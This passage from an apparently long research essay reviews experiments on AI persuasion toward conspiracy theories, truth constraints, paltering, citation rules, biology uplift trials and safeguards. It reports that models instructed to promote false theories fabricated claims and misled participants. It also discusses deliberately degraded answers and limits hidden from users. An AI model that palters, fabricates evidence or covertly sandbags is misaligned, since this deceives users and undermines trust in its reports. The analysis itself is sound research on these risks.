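Participants showed little sign of noticing that the model was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the model that promoted the theory higher for the strength of its arguments (4.11 out of 5, versus 3.84) and for telling them something new. They rated both versions about equally unbiased.

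The size of the constraint's effect is uncertain. The third experiment added the constraint and also stopped inviting the model to lie, so some of the improvement may come from the second change. Few ordinary products invite a model to lie, so adding a truth constraint to one might change less. The researchers also recruited participants separately for each experiment, and those in the third were about eleven years younger on average than those in the second. But arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both groups, so the third group was not simply harder to persuade. Costello and colleagues did not preregister the third experiment, though it repeated the registered design of the second.

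### Refusals and weaker arguments

The truth constraint worked in two ways. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it did not try to. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the other 85.2%, the model promoted the theory but had only 64% of the effect it had without the constraint.

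A rough calculation shows how much each route contributed. For the overall rise to be 4.55 points, the conversations in which the model obeyed must have averaged

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points.

Compared with the 11.9 points of the second experiment, the loss from weaker arguments is then

0.852 × (11.9 − 7.8) ≈ 3.5 points,

and the loss from refusals and reversals is

0.148 × (11.9 + 14.4) ≈ 3.9 points.

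Costello and colleagues attribute the result largely to the model's failure to comply, but on these figures the weaker arguments mattered almost as much. The split is approximate because the model may have refused mainly when a theory had especially little supporting evidence.

When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model was willing to promote the theory, the advantage of arguing against it shrank to about three points and was barely significant (p = 0.045). So much of the advantage in the table depends on the model changing sides, which an operator trying to promote a conspiracy theory would try to prevent.

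### Misleading with true statements

The remaining rise in belief came mostly from accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means misleading people with statements that are each true.

Suppose a model has to persuade someone that aircraft trails are part of a secret government programme. It could point out that governments have seeded clouds to make rain for decades, that the US military did so secretly during the Vietnam War, and that some aircraft trails last for hours. All three statements are true, and the model could cite a good source for each. Together they suggest a conclusion that does not follow. The trails are ice crystals that form when water vapour in engine exhaust freezes.

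Even without the truth constraint, the model could persuade people without making many false claims. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief by 11.5 points, nearly the same as the average. In the third experiment, the most accurate quarter raised it by only 5.1 points. The constraint may therefore have changed more than the share of false claims, for example by making the model more hesitant. Or the most accurate conversations in the second experiment may still have been less accurate than those in the third.

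Paltering is also harder to correct, because a corrector looking for false claims would find few in an argument built from true ones. After the first two experiments, GPT-4o read the transcript of each conversation that had promoted a theory and rebutted the false claims in it. Belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second. These results are encouraging, but real deceivers do not arrange a correction immediately afterwards.

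News stories can mislead in the same way without AI. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how much Facebook stories had discouraged Americans from getting a Covid vaccine. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), they tested 130 headlines on thousands of people, used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed stories, and combined each prediction with the story's number of views.

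Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. In total, unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced people's intention to get it 46 times as much as the flagged stories did. The most viewed story, from a respected news outlet, reported that a doctor had died two weeks after vaccination. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was to blame.

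The 46-fold difference comes from reach. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) notes that false stories were more persuasive per view. The estimates also rest on people's stated intentions, and unflagged stories were not necessarily true. Still, the most damaging headline would have passed a citation check, because the article existed, came from a reputable publisher, and supported the claim that a doctor had died after vaccination.

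Scholarly sources can also be used to mislead. *Quantifying Public Engagement With Science and Malinformation on COVID-19 Vaccines* traces the spread of a published piece that attracted exceptional attention online, and finds that antivaccine sources were the most likely to share it. The study describes *malinformation* as claims put together without adequate context to create a misleading and harmful picture.

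### Differences between newer models

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested whether the safeguards developers build into their models work like a truth constraint. They assigned 1,272 participants to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | Change in belief when told to promote it | False claims when told to promote it |
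|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. This shows that a developer can build something like a truth constraint into a capable model, so that it holds even when the operator asks for lies. The other three developers had not done so. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

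Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, yet it raised belief at least as much. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the other evidence that a persuasive case for a false theory does not depend on how many of its claims are false.

### What people would share

The fourth experiment also looked at whether people who had changed their minds would tell others. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it.

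After conversations arguing against the theories, the share of participants who would probably publish a post supporting their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. Conversations promoting the theories were much less effective. The share who would probably publish a supportive post rose by 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 with Grok 4, both just short of statistical significance. It did not clearly change with Gemini 3 Pro, and it fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2.

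GPT-5.2's refusals do not explain the gap, because arguing against a theory still shifted posts about three times as much as arguing for it in conversations where the models followed their instructions. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they publish because spreading falsehoods can harm their reputation. In terms of the earlier inequality, only people who share a claim under their own name, rather than just believing it, face a loss *L* if it turns out to be false.

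This may limit how far a deception spreads from person to person, though the participants only imagined publishing their posts. It offers less protection when the deceiver can reach each member of the audience directly, or when the harm comes from what people do privately, such as voting or deciding whether to get vaccinated.

### More claims, more persuasion

Several experiments suggest that AI models persuade people mainly by supplying many facts, or statements that sound like facts. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed British political issues with 76,977 people. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the strategies tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points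 of opinion change.

The same instruction, to concentrate on facts, often made models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. One possible reason is that a model starts making up facts when asked for more of them.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

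A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with people, including champion debaters. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were more persuasive than every group of people. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across 13 conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

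Listeners could barely tell when a speaker was being inaccurate. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. The models' average effect did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up 5 to 10 months later.

An argument loses most of its persuasive effect without facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had models argue against conspiracy theories that people already believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points with the usual instructions, but by only 3.8 points when the model could not use evidence and reasoning.

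The same experiment suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. In one condition, the model gave much shorter replies, with about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. At 0.30 points per claim, this should have reduced persuasion by about 2.6 points. Instead, belief fell slightly more than with the longer replies, and the margin of error allowed for at most a 1.5-point loss of persuasion. A few facts that answer a person's own reasons may persuade as well as a long list.

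The choice of facts may also explain why the truth constraint weakened the model's arguments. Conversations in the second and third experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues contained almost the same number of checkable claims, 12.6 and 12.0 on average, so the model still had enough claims to make. But the accurate facts available to it may have supported the theories less well. A truth constraint might weaken a one-sided argument much less on an ordinary political question, where both sides have plenty of relevant facts.

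### From a truth constraint to a citation rule

None of the four experiments required the model to give sources. A truth constraint and a citation rule would both block some false statements, but they treat others differently:

| Statement | Under a truth constraint | Under a citation rule |
|---|---|---|
| An invented statistic | Forbidden, if the model recognises it as false | Needs a source, which a reader can check |
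| A false claim on a planted page | Forbidden, if the model recognises it as false | Allowed, with an accurate citation |
| A true fact without its context | Allowed | Allowed |
| A true fact with no available source | Allowed | Forbidden |

A citation rule lets people other than the model judge what is true, which helps when the model is wrong or its supplier has an agenda. A truth constraint relies on the model's own judgement, but that judgement produced the refusals and reversals that account for about half of the constraint's effect. A model that only has to cite something may not need to change sides, because the web has pages supporting almost any conspiracy theory. But searching for sources might also bring up pages that refute the theory and cause a similar reversal. The experiments can't show which would happen.

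When standard GPT-4o promoted theories without a truth constraint, the fact-checker rated 22.8% of its claims false. Even a perfectly enforced citation rule that removed all of those would leave more than three quarters of its claims in place.

The accuracy figures come from Perplexity's Sonar, an AI model that searches the web. Sonar scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false. Earlier research found that its verdicts agree well with those of professional fact-checkers, but fabricated evidence can mislead AI judges. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 recognised 96% of a set of realistic false claims as false, but as few as 59% after it had seen evidence fabricated to support them. Planted web pages could similarly mislead a checker that searches the web. The changes in belief don't depend on Sonar, because participants reported those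 themselves.

An operator who wants to deceive people can leave the truth constraint out of the instructions, just as they could leave out a citation rule. GPT-5.2 mostly resisted such an operator, but the operator could have chosen one of the other three models or a downloadable one.

A truth constraint does have one practical advantage over a citation rule: accurate wording survives copying, while links often do not.

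### Experiments that vary the sources

A direct test would give people the same persuasive AI text with and without sources, for both true and false conclusions. Some experiments closely resemble parts of this design.

In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 Americans to write a short essay on a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Everyone used the same AI search model. One group saw no sources, and four groups each saw them in a different layout: a list that readers had to open, cards that appeared when they hovered over a citation, a list below the answer, or a sidebar with each source next to the text it supported.

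Only the sidebar significantly increased agreement with the claims about the topic. People in the sidebar group hovered over sources 24 times on average, but the average number of clicks was below one in each of the four groups. The sidebar may therefore have persuaded people by keeping evidence in view, without leading them to read it.

This result needs to be replicated. It was the only significant one among eight estimates for agreement, and its p-value was just below the usual threshold of 0.05 or somewhat lower; He and Liu do not give the exact value. Their analysis also adjusted for hovering and clicking, and because the layouts affected both, this adjustment can distort comparisons between layouts. In addition, the model was answering questions and had not been instructed to persuade.

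Two other findings concern AI messages that moved people towards the truth. In *Just the Facts*, belief in conspiracy theories fell further when the model's first message relied more on credible sources and expert consensus. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people moved further towards the truth when a message cited sources with different political leanings than when all its sources leaned the same way.

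Both findings are correlations, because the researchers did not assign the sources at random. A model may cite more sources when the evidence is stronger, and the evidence may be what persuades people. The experiment in *Just the Facts* that removed facts also removed most of the sources, so it can't separate their effects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that future experiments vary sourcing independently.

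### Which side gains more from sources

One argument that sources favour the truthful is that true claims are easier to source than false ones. Another is that honest speakers can ask for evidence that the other side does not have. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this soon after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. A conversation with a model still reduced people's belief in their theories by about 7 points more than a conversation on an unrelated topic, and by 5.6 points more than a plain list of the known facts. The model relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older theories, and more on urging caution and pointing people to credible sources. A similar experiment after the killing of the activist Charlie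 Kirk in 2025 had similar results.

The opposing view is that sources make selective evidence look thorough. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral found that citations raise trust slightly, and in the experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions. If sources strengthened true and misleading arguments equally, the ratio between their effects would not change. For example, if sources added 10% to the effect of standard GPT-4o in the second experiment, it would lower belief by 14.2 points and raise it by 13.1. The ratio would still be 1.1, but the misleading conversations would do more damage.

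The outcome therefore depends on whether people read the sources. Most do not, and they may give a selective argument the same extra trust as an honest one. The number of claims makes checking harder still. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with a full article needed 46 seconds per correct judgement. At that rate, checking 37 claims would take about 28 minutes, twice as long as the typical conversation in which the models made them.

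A reader who opens the source can sometimes find what a palterer left out. The article about the doctor said the cause of death was uncertain. In another example from Allen, the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Trump. The headline did not mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

In these cases, a link can lead the reader to evidence that an accurate sentence leaves out. It helps much less when that evidence is in a different source. For example, a history of cloud seeding in Vietnam may be completely reliable and still not mention what aircraft trails are made of.

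## Whether citations hinder users who want the information for themselves

Citations do little to stop people who want information for their own use, because these people have no audience to check the citations. Accurate citations probably help them. How much they help is uncertain, because the main trials of AI and dangerous research did not compare the same tool with and without citations.

### Ten answers that all have to be right

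An invented example shows how much accurate sources could help. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a user asks an AI tool about each one. Each answer is right with a probability of 0.9, and a single wrong answer ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten answers are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

Now suppose the tool attaches a source to each answer, and the user opens the sources and fixes 80% of the errors. The chance of an error at each step falls from 10% to 2%, and the chance of getting everything right becomes

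0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

Nothing in this calculation depends on what the user intends. The sources help someone planning a crime exactly as much as someone repairing a boiler. Changing the assumptions changes the size of the benefit:

| Assumption | Success without sources | Success with sources |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 35% | 82% |
| The user also replaces 5% of the right answers with wrong ones | 35% | 51% |
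| Each answer is right with a probability of 0.99 | 90% | 98% |
| The practical work succeeds one time in twenty, even with perfect information | 1.7% | 4.1% |

Sources add less as models improve, because there are fewer errors left to catch. They also add less when the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A catch rate of 80% is generous, since many citations don't support their claims and readers miss some errors even when they have the full source. But a failed step can reveal a mistake, so a patient user without sources might do better than 35%.

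The basic example also leaves out practical skill, materials, money and the need for secrecy. Including them makes success unlikely with or without sources. But sources still more than double the chance of success, which matters if success would be catastrophic.

### What the biology trials found

Most of the public evidence comes from biology. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such tests try to measure *uplift*, or how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task.

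*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. In it, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on a virology procedure with both peaceful and harmful uses. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, though the AI group got further through most of the procedures. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

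Wrong answers held the AI group back. On one task, the AI group sent in its first requests sooner than the internet group, but the models often recommended the wrong materials, so both groups asked for the right ones about equally often. Sources might have exposed some of these errors, though Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer. Written sources would probably have helped less with manual technique. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes skill in performing complex procedures as one of the main barriers to misuse.

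AI made a bigger difference to desk work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that it raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. They think that correcting errors, and to a lesser extent consulting resources, may explain the improvement better than the models' explanations do. Their estimate for error correction is very imprecise, but it fits the ten-step example.

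About 83% of the participants with access to AI tried to verify its answers. Yet the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that some novices rejected good advice.

On a long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start, and the AI group then did no better than the internet group (0.53 against 0.58). The researchers suspect that the paper made a literature search unnecessary. If so, much of the tool's value on such tasks comes from leading people to the right document, which a good citation also does. But the result has other possible explanations, because the models sometimes refused to help on this task and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section.

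Citations might help a trained person with bad intentions more than a novice, because expertise affects who can benefit from checking a model's output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes testers using a model with web search and research tools. They found it very reliable for reviewing literature but too optimistic in its plans, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward.

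More reliable models also seem to produce better plans. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's risk assessment from April 2026, reports that participants in a virology planning trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview and 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6, though nobody produced a complete protocol.

OpenAI's early assessment of deep research is the most direct evidence about a tool that cites its sources. In February 2025, OpenAI concluded that the agent could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. One outside tester used the agent to find the social media accounts and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence. Citing sources did not prevent any of these results. OpenAI tested its models with and without web browsing but did not test whether citations changed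 the risk.

A direct test would give one group an AI tool with citations and another the same tool without them, on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. The test would have to be large, because Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and citations alone would probably have a smaller effect. Desk-based tasks would be cheaper and suit the question better, since citations mainly improve information.

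### Whether better research tools speed up AI development

Some people who worry about powerful AI object that better research tools would also help companies build it faster. The ten-step example partly supports them, because an AI engineer who can check claims against earlier papers wastes less time on methods that don't work. OpenAI said in its assessment that the deep research model's progress on coding tasks increased its potential to accelerate AI research, although it still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI progress.

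In his essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden answers the objection by distinguishing two uses of AI. Some tools help people understand and predict the world, through forecasting, policy analysis, strategy or philosophy, while others help them build technology, including new AI systems, biotechnology and robots. He suspects, but isn't confident, that it would be good if the first kind improved faster. New technologies could cause accidents or be misused, and people who understand the world better might be able to reduce these dangers.

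Finnveden gives four reasons to think that understanding the world and building technology can advance separately. People who build technology usually get better feedback from experiments, and precise mathematical models are easier for them to make and more useful. Their problems also tend to be more specialised, while understanding the world often means combining messy information from many fields. Finally, political bias distorts thinking about society more than thinking about engineering. If the two kinds of work need different methods, developers could concentrate on those that mostly help understanding, such as ways to supervise AI on questions whose answers are hard to test.

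He admits that all four differences have exceptions. He also warns that general progress could overtake specialised work, either because more computing power solves the same problem or because companies with far more money do it better.

Traceability probably favours understanding slightly, mainly because people who are trying to understand something get less feedback on errors. Suppose an engineer's software tests already catch 80% of the errors in the ten-step example, which gives an 82% chance of success. If checking sources catches 80% of the remaining errors, the chance rises to 0.996¹⁰, or about 96%. For an analyst with no such tests, checking sources would raise the chance from 35% to 82%. The analyst therefore gains much more, provided that checking catches the same share of errors in both jobs.

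This advantage has limits. Sources can support the facts behind a forecast but not the prediction itself, because the event hasn't happened yet. Finnveden counts biological research as building, but good sources may be especially valuable there because a failed laboratory experiment can waste weeks. Traceability might favour policy analysis over software engineering without slowing dangerous biological research.

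### Staying close to published material

A better argument for citations is that requiring them for every claim keeps a tool close to what others have published. The tool can't pass on an undocumented trick or an original idea as fact. Anthropic's scale for rating uplift, which runs from 0 to 4, gives this argument some support. A basic synthesis of published work scores only 1, while biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, for specific information that saves an expert time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

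But a citation rule might not lower that score much. Testers found that the model rarely had novel ideas, so most of its help may already come from published work. Filling a gap in someone's knowledge often requires only a textbook from another field. A tool can also combine correctly cited facts into something that no single source contains, such as a profile of a private person drawn from scattered web pages.

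Requiring a tool to state only what it can cite would hinder these users more if the provider also controlled which documents the tool could search. Removing a dangerous document would then also stop the tool from supplying the same facts from memory, unless another searchable document contained them. The provider would first have to decide which documents are dangerous, and users could still look for them with an ordinary search engine.

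### The record a provider could use

A list of the sources a person has consulted could also help a provider notice or investigate misuse. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that people with bad intentions disguise dangerous requests as ordinary research. The pages a person opened over several weeks may look suspicious even if a single question looks innocent. After an attack, investigators could use the list to work out what the attacker had learned.

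Most of this benefit comes from keeping search records, which a provider can do without showing the user any citations. Citations could still add to it, because they link each page to a particular statement in the answer.

Searching such records for suspects would produce many false alarms. Suppose one user in 100,000 is dangerous, and a program flags 90% of dangerous users and 1% of honest ones. It would flag about 1,100 honest people for every dangerous one. Many of them would be students and scientists who read the same papers for good reasons, and they would lose some privacy while staff reviewed their work. The search would also miss people who run a downloaded model, because the provider has no record of their use.

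### What refusals and access rules do that citations cannot

A citation arrives with the information, so it doesn't withhold an answer as a refusal does, or limit who can get it as an access rule or identity check does.

| Measure | What it can prevent | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Citation rule | Statements without a source | Fewer answers on poorly documented subjects |
| Refusal, or handover to a weaker model | Full answers to risky requests | Blocked questions and interrupted work |
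| Access rule | Use of the strongest features by people outside approved groups | Exclusion of people without a suitable institution |
| Identity check | Anonymous use and false claims about who is asking | Less privacy and a wait for approval |

Claude Fable 5 shows how much blocking can hinder users. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request, it goes to a less capable model. At launch, this happened to almost all biology questions. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules so that more people could get help with symptoms and laboratory results, cutting these handovers by about 85%, according to Constantin.

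People who work in biology can lose a lot when a tool blocks their questions. In one of Anthropic's exercises, biologists worked with AI specialists to protect a crop against an engineered disease, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Identity checks can restore some of that access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with beneficial projects in these fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI similarly limits GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its model for the life sciences, to trusted organisations and qualified scientists. Checks outside the conversation help because a model can't confirm what users write about themselves. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted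 unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

These measures also fail. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards of mid-2025 models. This is weaker evidence than their summary suggests, since people may not mention every difficulty, but it shows that refusals were not a serious obstacle for most of them.

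Refusing to help with one step may also achieve less when the user can check the others. Suppose the tool refuses one step in the ten-step example, and the user has a 50% chance of getting that step right by other means. Without sources, the refusal lowers the chance of success from 35% to 19%. With sources for the other nine steps, the chance is 42%, which is higher than the 35% with neither refusals nor sources.

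Developers could also give poor answers on purpose, which traceability would make harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible but wrong answer may deter a determined user better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. Anthropic tried something related in June 2026, when it made Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop advanced AI models. A reader in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quoted the original announcement that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic later revised the document to say that the limits no longer differed in nature from its other safeguards.

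A user who can compare each answer with its source has a good chance of noticing errors the tool introduced deliberately. This makes such errors a weaker deterrent, but it also protects honest researchers, who would otherwise have no way of knowing that the tool had wrongly flagged them as a threat.
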